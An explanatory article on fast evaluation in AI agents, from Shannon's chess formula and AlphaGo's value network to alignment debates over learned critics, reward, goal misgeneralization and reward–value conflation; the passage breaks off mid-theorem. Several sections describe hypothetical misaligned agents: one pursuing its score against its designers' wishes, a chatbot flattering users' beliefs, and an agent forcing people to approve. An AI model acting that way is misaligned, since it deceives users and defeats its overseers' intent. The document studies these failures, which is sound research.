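# Fast evaluation in AI agents and the risk that it diverges from the intended goal

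## Why agents rely on fast evaluation

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions, usually to bring about a result its designers want. That result is often many steps away. A program that plays a board game, runs a warehouse or writes software for several hours cannot work out all the consequences of each possible action, so it needs a quick way to tell promising situations from poor ones. Programmers can write such a scoring rule by hand, or a training process can produce one from experience.

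Fast evaluation is a quick score that an agent gives to a situation or plan by pattern or rule, without working out the final consequences. Some writers call this score an "intuition-based utility function", a phrase with no settled definition in the research literature. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, worry that the score may stop reflecting how well a situation or plan serves the intended goal. That goal is what the designers want the agent to bring about, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. The risk is greatest in situations unlike those in which the score was developed. Chess is a good first example because its goal is undisputed, yet a program still cannot aim at it directly.

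### Shannon's evaluation function

The rules of chess assign a win, draw or loss only to finished games. But chess has no dice or hidden cards, so in principle every unfinished position also has a definite status: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote this status as a function of the position P, where f(P) is +1 if White can win, 0 if the position is a draw and −1 if Black can win. A program that had this function would play perfectly by looking one move ahead and taking the move with the best value. A few games have a simple version of this function. In Nim, where players remove matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes in binary separates won positions from lost ones.

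Nobody knows such a formula for chess. A machine could instead try to play out every line to the end, but there are too many. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ continuations, and a 40-move game gives (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A table of the correct move for every position is also impractical, since it would have to list around 10⁴³ positions.

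Shannon therefore proposed an approximate function. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it comes to this:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The 200 for the king is an artificial way to account for checkmate, and any number large enough to outweigh the other terms would work. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates. He also warned that the principles behind the formula "only have a kind of statistical validity" and that each probably has counterexamples.

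Later programmers mostly added terms. *Chess*, a set of university course notes (Cafiero, 2026), reproduces part of a hand-written evaluation from the chess program Stockfish, with terms for threats, space, passed pawns, king safety and the squares pieces stand on. The evaluation still depends heavily on the coefficients given to these terms.

The shortest possible checkmate shows how far the score from Shannon's formula can differ from the result. White moves a pawn to f3, Black moves one to e5, White moves another to g4, and Black's queen gives checkmate on h4. Neither side has captured anything, so every material term in the formula is zero, yet White has lost and the exact function gives −1. The mobility term does lower White's score by 3.8 points, because White has no legal move and Black would have 38 if it were Black's turn, but that is less than the formula deducts for losing a rook.

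Errors also run the other way. When White captures a queen in an even exchange, the formula puts White nine points ahead until Black recaptures a move later. Shannon's answer was to apply the formula only in quiet positions, with no exchange under way, and to reach those positions by search, which means working out several possible futures and comparing them before acting. The program assumes that White picks the move i with the highest score after Black has picked the reply j that lowers the score most:

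max over i of [ min over j of f(position after i and j) ]

In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Searching ahead like this corrects both of the errors above. Looking one exchange further shows that the queens are level again, and following the checkmate line until the king is captured adds the king's 200 points to the score. Shannon noted that such a program will give up its queen to deliver mate, provided that the whole combination falls within its computing limits. Beyond those limits the program has only the formula, and it reaches them quickly, since searching three moves for each side already takes about 10⁹ evaluations.

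### The vocabulary, with a chess program as the example

Most of the terms in this subject come from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error with numerical feedback. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The agent receives a list of measurements describing the world and chooses among possible actions. A reward function outside the agent gives feedback, and training adjusts the agent's behavior to maximize the total reward. The table applies these terms to a chess program that learns by playing.

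| Term | Meaning | In the chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that chooses actions in the light of its situation | The program that picks the moves |
| State | The situation at one moment | The pieces on the board, the side to move, castling rights |
| Policy | A rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state | "In this position, move the knight to f3" |
| Reward function | The training signal, which gives a number to each state or step | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and for every unfinished position |
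| Value function | An estimate of how much reward will follow from a state | 0.6 for a position that leads to a win 80% of the time and a loss 20% |
| Utility function | A function that ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them | A win above a draw, a draw above a loss |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the situations in training and those the agent now meets | Training on ordinary games, then a match with the back-row pieces shuffled |

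Reward and value are easy to confuse. The reward function is part of the training set-up and returns zero throughout the middle of the game. The value function forecasts future reward, so it is useful during that period, when reward gives no guidance. Utility comes from a different tradition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, some utility function represents them. The theorem is about the agent's preferences and leaves open how, or whether, the agent calculates utility when it acts.

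Shannon's formula and a learned value function are both fast evaluations. Researchers disagree over whether such an evaluation is only an estimate of the agent's goal or can become the goal.

### Learned evaluation in AlphaGo

Hand-written evaluation failed in Go for decades. Players place stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround territory. They have about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, recalled in the *Game Changer* interview *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI* that he and a colleague could see that combining hand-coded rules with brute-force search would not work for Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned its evaluation instead, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none.

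Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, begin from the same difficulty as Shannon. Every position s has an optimal value v\*(s), the outcome under perfect play, and no computer can search far enough to find it. AlphaGo cuts the search off at some position and puts an approximate value v(s) in place of everything below it. DeepMind obtained that approximation in stages:

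1. A neural network learned to predict the moves of human players from 30 million positions on an internet Go server. On positions it had not trained on, it picked the human move 57% of the time.
2. This policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training shifted the network towards moves that led to wins.
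3. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner when the improved policy played both sides.

The quantity that the value network estimates is

vᵖ(s) = E[ z | the game stands at s and both players follow policy p ]

where z is the final result and E is the average over possible continuations. Two approximations therefore stand between the number and the real goal. The network approximates the results of one policy's games, and that policy's games stand in for perfect play. Training gives no direct check on either for kinds of position that the policy never reaches.

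DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result. The network memorized how particular games had ended, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The problem in the first attempt was overfitting, a failure to generalize even to new positions of a familiar kind. Distribution shift is a harder test because the kind of position changes as well.

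One pass through the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out games from the position with the strong policy, and it used 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo still played best when it gave equal weight to the network's score and the results of fast playouts to the end of the game. That version won at least 95% of its games against the other variants of the program.

The value network's judgment fits a common description of intuition fairly well. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts a definition from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research: a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon concludes that "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In *Michael Redmond on Intuition*, a transcript of his remarks during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the professional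 Go player similarly calls intuition a "half-memory", something players know without knowing why. The value network draws on past games to respond immediately to a new board, and it outputs a single number with no account of the steps. With Shannon's formula, by contrast, a programmer can list the terms that put one position above another. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2017), a blog post from Utrecht University about a later version of the program, calls the program's knowledge entirely implicit, meaning that people can get at it only by playing against the machine.

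*Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports a talk in which Kahneman himself said that AI seemed to be mimicking the skills of "System 1", his name for fast and effortless thinking, as opposed to the slow deliberation of "System 2". The comparison suits AlphaGo's networks better than the whole program, which also searches. Ashton and Franklin make a similar comparison for trained policies, but they warn that psychologists dispute the two-system theory and that resembling it does not add to an algorithm's scientific standing.

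### When fast judgment deserves trust

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders and intensive-care nurses. Their joint article asks when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and they agreed on two conditions:

- The environment must be regular. There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and the events that follow.
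- The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is quick and unequivocal.

An experienced fire commander can learn to sense when a burning building is about to collapse, because buildings usually give some sign first and the commander has attended many fires. A stock trader has no such stable cues to learn from, however many years they work, because a share's price already reflects whatever public information might have predicted it. Some uncertain environments can still be learned, such as poker, where better judgment reliably wins more. Even plentiful feedback does not guarantee sound intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and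 because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Few activities satisfy both conditions as well as board games do. The rules stay the same, the result is unambiguous, and a program can play millions of games. Kahneman and Klein count chess among the few activities in which a master will not meet a truly new challenge. Success in games is therefore weak evidence that fast evaluation works elsewhere. Even in Go, programs have badly misjudged some positions.

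A novel situation can break the condition of regularity, because a cue that used to go with one outcome may now go with another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structure. They reasonably attribute the firefighters' difficulty to a lack of opportunity to learn, since few crews have ever fought such a fire. But the damage also changes what the cues mean. Signs that indicate a sound structure in an intact tower no longer do so, and more practice on intact towers would only strengthen the wrong association. A trained network under distribution shift can be in the same position. One of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building and using an algorithm is a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete, and they want people to keep watching for such changes.

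It would help if an evaluator could tell when a case was unfamiliar. Human experts have some advantage here, at least on Klein's account, because part of real expertise is noticing that a case fits no known pattern. However, confidence is a poor guide, and Kahneman and Klein agree that people can't tell a sound intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. AlphaGo's value network returns a single number for any board, whether or not its training included anything similar, with no separate indication of whether that number is reliable.

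### A substitute that the agent makes for itself

The designers of Shannon's program and AlphaGo decided to include a fast evaluation. In a 2012 online discussion of AI safety, a commenter argued that a capable agent would have to develop one by itself. The discussion had begun with a proposal for making a chess AI indifferent between moving its queen out of danger and leaving it under attack. If moving the queen has expected utility A and leaving it has expected utility B, the AI would receive a bonus of A − B for leaving it, so it would have no reason to prefer either option.

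The commenter objected that no practical chess AI calculates A or B. Its real utilities are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If it can look only ten moves ahead, and no game ends within ten moves, those utilities do not help it choose a move. It would have to invent a second utility function that it can compute, such as material advantage ten moves ahead, and maximize that. When programming a chess engine, the commenter would also use a substitute, but would depart from it whenever that seemed fit, because it does not matter in itself.

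Faster hardware would not remove the need for fast evaluation. The commenter imagined a machine that performs 10³⁰ operations per second and predicted that, without substitute functions, it would still lose to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Shannon's figures support this prediction. With 10³ continuations for each pair of moves, 10³⁰ operations cover ten moves by each side, even if scoring a position takes only one operation. Computing for an hour instead of a second adds little more than one move by each side. A program can look deeper by skipping unpromising lines, but it needs another quick judgment to decide which lines to skip.

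The other side gave a reasonable answer about indifference. It argued that if someone changes the ultimate utility function, the AI will devise a new substitute to suit it, without anyone having to calculate A or B. For example, the AI might play anything for the first three moves and pursue material from the fourth. The commenter was unconvinced and argued that efficient code derived from a goal is inflexible and does not contain the goal as a part that someone can swap out.

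These were thought experiments about a machine that nobody had built. The commenter's claim about computation is essentially Shannon's, and it is stronger than the claim that an agent will drop the substitute when it sees fit. That second claim requires the agent to still have the real goal in a form it can consult and to be able to detect when the substitute has gone wrong. A programmer who has the rules of chess meets both requirements. Shannon's program meets them only when its search can reach a checkmate. AlphaGo's playouts provide a partial check because they run to the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. An agent working on a task without rules that determine the result may have only the score.

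## Whether the evaluation is an estimate of the goal or the goal itself

An agent may use its fast evaluation as a fallible estimate of something else it wants, as a chess player counts pieces to judge who is winning. Or a high score may be all the agent wants, in which case there is no other goal that the score could estimate wrongly. Here, an agent "wants" a particular result if its choices lead towards that result across many situations.

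The difference matters once the score diverges from the intended goal. An agent that uses the score as an estimate of that goal is then mistaken by its own standard, and better information or more search should help. If the score is itself the agent's goal, the agent has made no such mistake, and better information only makes it better at raising the score.

### A behavioral test

An agent that uses a score to estimate the goal behaves like one that treats the score as the goal, as long as the score and the goal agree. A test can distinguish the two agents by offering a choice where the agent can see that the score and the goal disagree. For example, option A has the higher score, but the agent's own information shows that only option B achieves the goal. If the agent chooses B, it was using the score as an estimate, but if it chooses A, the score itself governs its behavior.

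The agent and the people running the test must both be able to see the disagreement, because an agent that cannot tell that A fails might choose it in either case. The agent must also be able to carry out B, because failing to achieve a goal is not evidence of having a different one. *Focus*, an essay that proposes measuring how much a system is trying to accomplish a given goal, points out that a bad Go player seems no less goal-directed than a strong one.

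Black's king is on h8, behind pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and moves the queen to g8, giving check. The king cannot take the queen because the knight protects it, so the rook must. White is now nine points worse off by Shannon's formula, but the knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate. A chess engine whose search reaches the mate gives up the queen, so it was using material as an estimate of winning. If the mate lies beyond its search, the same engine keeps the queen. That does not show that material is its goal, because the search never reached the point where material and winning conflict.

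The result also depends on how the programmer scores positions, because search only carries those scores back from the end of a line to the present move. Shannon gave the king 200 points. If he had given it 5, the same search would not give up a nine-point queen for checkmate, and the program would appear to be designed to win material.

An agent can have a critic, the part of a trained agent that computes its value function, without doing any search. For example, a chess program might move to whichever position its critic scores highest. If its training included many mates of this kind, the critic may score the sacrifice highly and the program will play it. Otherwise it will probably keep the queen. In both cases, only the score determines the move. The test therefore gives the same result for every agent of this type, so it cannot distinguish an agent whose goal is the score from a device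 that has no goal.

During training, the critic was clearly an estimate, because the results of games corrected it. Once training stops, no part of the program corrects the score. In some systems, the critic does not choose the moves. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the critic helps to calculate changes to the policy, which then acts without it.

**An agent that plans with a learned critic.** *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent that learns to predict both its world and its long-term reward. It can imagine the result of a plan and have the critic score that result. A plan for running a business has no definite endpoint like checkmate, so however far ahead the agent looks, the critic must score the last state it imagines. Looking further ahead therefore replaces one of the critic's scores with another. The agent may correctly predict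 that its designers would object to the result and still follow the score, because the prediction has no effect unless the critic gives it weight.

### AlphaGo as a mixed case

AlphaGo has a learned critic, but its playouts run to the end of the game, so it does not fit neatly into any of these types. In *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, faul sname (2023) interprets the value network as an estimator of expected utility and the policy network as an "adaptation executor", which matches patterns without pursuing an outcome. faul sname asks why the program plays so much better with the policy network than without it, since a component that only recognizes normal-looking moves should add little if AlphaGo wins by reasoning about consequences.

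The author's favorite hypothesis was that the value network has small errors which search brings out. In a lost position that the network does not quite rate as lost, a move that disguises the loss would score higher than one that improves the chance of winning but exposes the weakness. The program would then be raising its score at the expense of winning, though the author thought it more likely that the explanation was a misreading of the paper or something else entirely.

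The replies offered a simpler explanation, that the policy network guides the search toward likely moves. One commenter cited a position in the AlphaGo paper where the network gave 35% probability to the move that turned out best. A uniform guess over the board's 361 points would give that move about 0.3%, so the network would make the search roughly 120 times more efficient. The commenter then noticed that AlphaGo without this network still used a simpler move predictor, so the real saving is smaller. Even so, this explanation accounts for the result without any fault in the value network. It also means that AlphaGo's fast judgments serve different purposes, and an error in the policy network changes which moves the program considers rather than how it ranks the results.

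A page published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, treats AlphaGo as a whole as aimed at winning. It holds that the best prediction of AlphaGo's next move is whatever leads to a winning board, and that anyone who could forecast a systematic departure from this would have found an inefficiency. Divergence from winning is then an error by definition. This is a reasonable description of a strong player within the game, but it assumes that the program's goal is to win, which is the point in question.

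### The objective in training and the objective learned

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik (2019) distinguishes what a system was optimized for from what the system itself optimizes for. Manufacturers can optimize a bottle cap heavily for its purpose, but the cap has no goal of its own. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet few people care about replication in itself. Mikulik notes that if they did, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. A trained agent might have no goal, like the bottle cap, or a goal other than the one it was optimized for, like humans, or it might resemble neither.

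The argument is that the reward function cannot be what the policy pursues, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, and the training algorithm uses the reward afterwards to adjust the policy. At best, the policy has learned some internal objective that matches the reward function.

Mikulik's example is an agent that learns to find the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red. The designers then move it to mazes with blue exit doors and red objects. It may still find the exits, or it may break down and walk into walls. It may also go straight to a red object every time. Researchers call this last outcome goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains competent but pursues something other than the intended goal.

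The maze shows which objective the agent learned, but finding out whether redness was only its estimate of where the exit was requires observing what it does after reaching the red object. If the agent stays there, it was pursuing red things, and if it moves on and tries the blue door, it was using red as a clue. A training process that ended each run at the door would have given the agent no practice at this choice, so its training score could not show which it was doing.

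Mikulik expects the two objectives to differ by default. Many objectives produce the same behavior in training, and limited computing power gives an agent reason to learn a proxy that is easier to compute than the intended objective. Observers can infer the learned objective from behavior or look for it inside the network. Mikulik preferred the second method but in 2019 described learned systems as almost hopelessly opaque. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) describes researchers as still very far from being able to read an AI's values from its network.

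### Reward as a cause of behavior

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies a version of the behavioral test to reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. He doubts that training usually produces such agents.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button causes this strengthening. It could now press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has not made that result attractive.

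Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Turner is replying to the objection that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it.

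Theorems also show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner accepts these theorems but denies that their conditions hold in practice. In value iteration, one such algorithm, a large reward in one state raises the estimated value of every state from which the agent can reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, the agent would eventually travel there to take it. A real agent that tried every action to learn this would soon destroy itself.

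Turner states most of the claim's limits himself. In 2023 he added that it concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. He expects capable agents to have some weaker desire for reward. He also allows that training on many unrelated tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. He had not tried to analyze reinforcement learning applied to a pretrained language model. Developers now build many agents this way, so the argument does not establish what those agents pursue.

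If Turner is right that reward is not the agent's goal, then the critic's forecast of reward is part of what shapes the policy, not an estimate of that goal.

*Two notions of a goal* (2025) accepts part of this, but distinguishes target states, which an agent tries to bring about, from a success metric, the quantity by which the agent learns which states are valuable. On this view, reward is a success metric but not usually a target state. An agent that keeps learning needs a common quantity for comparing options, because it must decide when to leave a known good one and try something that may be better. Once training ends, only the learned target states remain. This explains why the same critic can be an estimate during training and function as a goal afterwards.

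There is a similar dispute about human feelings. In *On Valence*, Carruthers compares two theories of what makes a feeling pleasant or unpleasant. In one, pleasantness is a command, "more of this!". In the other, which he defends, it represents how good something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. His view allows feelings to be mistaken, because representations, unlike commands, can be false. But they would be mistaken about adaptive value, which, as Mikulik points out for replication, is not what most people want. So a score can be an estimate of something other than the agent's goal.

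### The critic as the source of values

In an agent that plans, the critic has a more direct influence because it chooses among the imagined results. The *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment* therefore treats it as the component that determines the agent's goals. Its example is an imaginary chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings and has access to the internal state of the part that predicts users' replies. The critic might learn to favor text that matches what the chatbot believes. But that internal state also contains a prediction of what the user believes, and text that matches this prediction will get better ratings whenever the user is mistaken. A critic that learned to favor text matching the user's beliefs would predict ratings very accurately, and the chatbot would tell people what they already think. The essay notes that current language models have no separate critic of this kind.

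*Human preferences as RL critic values* extends the idea to people and suggests that human preferences are largely a critic's estimates of future reward. A commenter objected that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that he prefers heroin. Learned behavior keeps him away from it, and although the critic shaped that behavior in the past, it now conflicts with how the critic would respond to the drug. The reply was that a person who thinks ahead also imagines withdrawal and poverty, which the critic scores very badly. This reply is persuasive for deliberate choices but less so for habits, which the author agrees may not involve the critic at all. A complete account of an agent's goals therefore has to include its policy as well as its critic.

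Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithms have no deep division between things people want as a means and things they want for their own sake. When he first owned a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, but after a while he was taking it out without knowing why. Credit assignment, the process that attaches value to whatever thoughts were active when a reward arrived, had attached value to reaching for the phone. The brain approves a thought in the same way whether or not its value comes from a further purpose.

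For an agent of this kind, the answer to the test may change over time, because a state can begin as evidence of something good and gradually become something the agent pursues whether or not it still indicates anything good. Byrnes does not think AI systems have to share this feature. He suggests that designers might record where each learned value came from, though he does not know whether this would work. Designers can also introduce the confusion of means with ends themselves, through the reward functions they write. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, analyzes such reward functions.

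### Why capable agents may need learned utility functions

A programmer can write down the goal of chess because the rules define a win. Some alignment researchers argue that nobody could do this for a capable agent with an open-ended task in the real world. Their example is an agent meant to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. The programmer must first decide what the utility function takes as input.

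- If the input is what the agent observes, paperclips count only while the agent is looking at them. It would do best to stare at paperclips instead of making more, and new or broken sensors would upset the function.
- If the input is the agent's internal description of the world, paperclips out of sight can count. But the programmer would need to know in advance how a much more capable system will represent paperclips, and the function could fail whenever learning changed that representation.

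They conclude that such agents will have to learn their utility functions from examples. This is an argument from difficulty, not a proof, but no obvious third input avoids both problems. The learned function is the designers' estimate of what they want, but it is also the agent's goal, because the agent has no better version to consult.

Its proponents argue that new examples could correct the function after deployment. They also expect it to generalize about as well as the agent's other abilities, since it would use the same kind of network. If an unfamiliar situation did break it, they expect the agent to become incoherent and therefore less dangerous. This last argument is weak, because an agent that consistently maximizes a broken function can still act coherently towards a result that nobody intended. Correction is a better reason for hope, but someone has to notice the fault in time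 to supply the examples.

### The objection that chess programs have no goals

*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that chess programs have no goal at all. After training, a chess program receives no reward for winning. It does not bait weak opponents into mistakes or seek out more games to win. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only available actions are legal chess moves, but only a few of them would still look like that in the wider world. Training on chess gives no reason to expect one of those few. The author counts something as a goal only if it gives a simple description of the system's utility function, and "trying to win" does not, because it predicts many actions the program never takes.

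An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, replied that chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could check them all. The employee added that MIRI uses chess to answer the common objections that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time. The objector answered that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs, and predicted that a language model trained to play chess would not acquire a desire to win.

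The objection is right that success at chess does not show that a program has a goal outside chess. But a program that can only output moves cannot seek more games, so the fact that it doesn't is poor evidence about what it would pursue if it could. The queen sacrifice still shows that, within the game, the program puts winning ahead of material. A program may therefore have a real goal in one range of situations and no defined goal beyond it, which is a serious problem for predicting its behavior under distribution shift.

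### Error or misaligned aim

Suppose Turner's cleaning robot has learned to give a high score to a floor with no trash on it, while the designers want the trash in the can. In the training rooms, clearing the floor meant putting the trash in the can. But a new office has a sofa, and the robot pushes the trash under it.

If the score is an estimate, the robot has made an error, and it will put the trash in the can once it sees what is under the sofa. On Mikulik's account, the robot may instead be aiming for a clear floor, in which case it would see the trash and leave it there. Even a faultless reward function could produce this misaligned aim, because a clear floor and a full can earned the same reward in training. On the view that the critic determines an agent's goals, the robot also has a misaligned aim if its critic values clear floors for their own sake. If Byrnes is right about means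 and ends, a clear floor may have begun as an estimate of the robot's goal and become the goal through practice.

Turner focuses on the habits that training strengthened. The designers could reward the robot for retrieving hidden trash without assuming that it wants the reward. If capable agents need learned utility functions, the designers could similarly give the robot examples of hidden trash with low scores. Someone who denies that such machines have goals would say that the robot simply malfunctioned in a room unlike those it trained in, and would see no reason to expect it to defend the hidden trash against a person who comes to remove it.

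What the evaluation has diverged from also matters. In *The alignment problem*, part of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes uses "inner alignment" for a value function that accurately estimates reward and "outer alignment" for a reward function that agrees with what the designers want. Improving inner alignment can do harm when the reward function is faulty. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes warns that continued training can fit an agent's motivations to the reward function so closely that the agent exploits its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the agent might force people to approve. A robot that learned only to like tidy rooms would have a less accurate value function, but also less reason to force approval.

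## Rewarding means as if they were ends

A common mistake in designing a reward function is to reward a state that is useful only because of what it leads to. An agent may then stay in that state and never reach the result that made it useful. Marklund and colleagues analyze this mistake, the conflation of reward and value.

The paper first gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show which is true. If she eats vegetables for her health, then health is a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to health.

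### The definition of conflation

Let r(s) be the reward that expresses what a person wants for its own sake in state s. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run, and they write r\* for the best average that any policy can achieve. The value of a state is the total reward that the best policy collects from there on, measured against that average at every step:

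V\*(s) = E[ (r(S₀) − r\*) + (r(S₁) − r\*) + (r(S₂) − r\*) + … | S₀ = s ]

A proxy reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy treats value as if it were reward, and at a β close to 0 it is almost correct. The constants c and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, makes no difference to which policy is best.

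### A three-state example

The paper's main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

- **Common state, reward 0.** "Move" takes the agent to the instrumental state with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- **Instrumental state, reward −1.** "Move" takes the agent to the terminal state, and "stay" keeps it in place.
- **Terminal state, reward M.** The agent always returns to the common state on the next step.

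Similarly, a mountaineer waits at base camp for clear weather, spends an unpleasant day on the rock face, enjoys a day at the summit and goes back to camp.

When M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Its average reward is (0 − 1 + 20)/102 = 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues call a policy with an average reward of −1 severely misaligned.

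Now suppose a designer sets the proxy reward of the instrumental state at +1 to encourage the agent, since every route to the terminal state goes through that state. The other two rewards remain correct. Staying in the instrumental state then earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while the full cycle averages only (0 + 1 + 20)/102 = 21/102, or about 0.21. An agent that maximizes the proxy will stay, and its true average will be −1. One visit to the terminal state still earns 20 times as much as one step in the instrumental state, but the agent gives it up because each visit commits it to another wait of about 100 steps.

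If the proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of x, staying is better than cycling when x > (x + 20)/102, which simplifies to x > 20/101, or about 0.198. The agent behaves perfectly below that threshold and as badly as it can above it, so no value of x produces a mild failure.

The degree of conflation at the switch is also small. The table gives each state's reward, its value relative to that of the common state, and a proxy that mixes 90% reward with 10% value.

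| State | Reward r | Value V\* | Proxy at β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The designer's +1 is equivalent to a conflation of about 10%, but the agent already switches at about 6%. This is enough because the instrumental state is only one step from the terminal state and has almost the same value, so even a small share of 18.6 outweighs the loss of 1.

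A larger prize therefore makes the failure easier to produce. Raising M also raises the value of the state just before it, so a smaller share of that value is enough to keep the agent there. When M is large and the wait is long, the switch comes at a conflation of roughly 1/M + ε. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, that is about 0.2%. The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues is that, in this example, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε will make the best policy under the proxy earn −1. Their proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so for a 10% conflation it requires an M of more than 900. These bounds guarantee the failure, but the worked example shows that it can begin with a much smaller prize.

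The same bonus is harmless, however, when the wait is short. If ε is 1/10, the full cycle takes 12 steps on average and earns 21/12, or 1.75, per step by the proxy. Staying earns only 1 per step, so the agent keeps moving.

### How human choices produce conflation

Designers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, because an agent that gets reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly. Conflation can also enter without anyone intending it, when a reward model learns from human choices. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one, and the training process adjusts the reward model to predict these choices. It assumes that

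P(the person prefers clip A to clip B) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. Equal totals give 50%, and a large difference gives a probability near 0 or 1.

This formula counts only the reward inside each clip, but people also think about what will happen next. Someone who sees White capture a queen will probably prefer that clip, because White is now likely to win, although the clip itself contains no win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model such a person by adding the value of the state in which the clip ends:

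score of a clip = total reward in the clip + V(final state)

They call this score the bootstrapped return, because an estimate stands in for rewards that have not yet arrived.

Marklund and colleagues prove what a reward model learns when a person chooses in this way but the model assumes the usual formula. Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state, and one ends in state a and the other in state b. The reward of the starting state is the same in both, so it cancels, and the person's choice depends only on V(a) − V(b). The reward model has to fit the same choices using reward alone, so it sets r̂(a) − r̂(b) equal to V(a) − V(b). With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which is a conflation of 100%.

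In the three-state example, the person compares a clip in which the agent moves from the common state to the instrumental state with one in which it stays put, and almost always prefers the first. From these choices, the reward model assigns the instrumental state itself a reward 18.6 higher than the common state's. Under this reward, staying in the instrumental state earns 18.6 a step and the full cycle only about 0.38, so the agent stays.

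A further theorem shows that this happens for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

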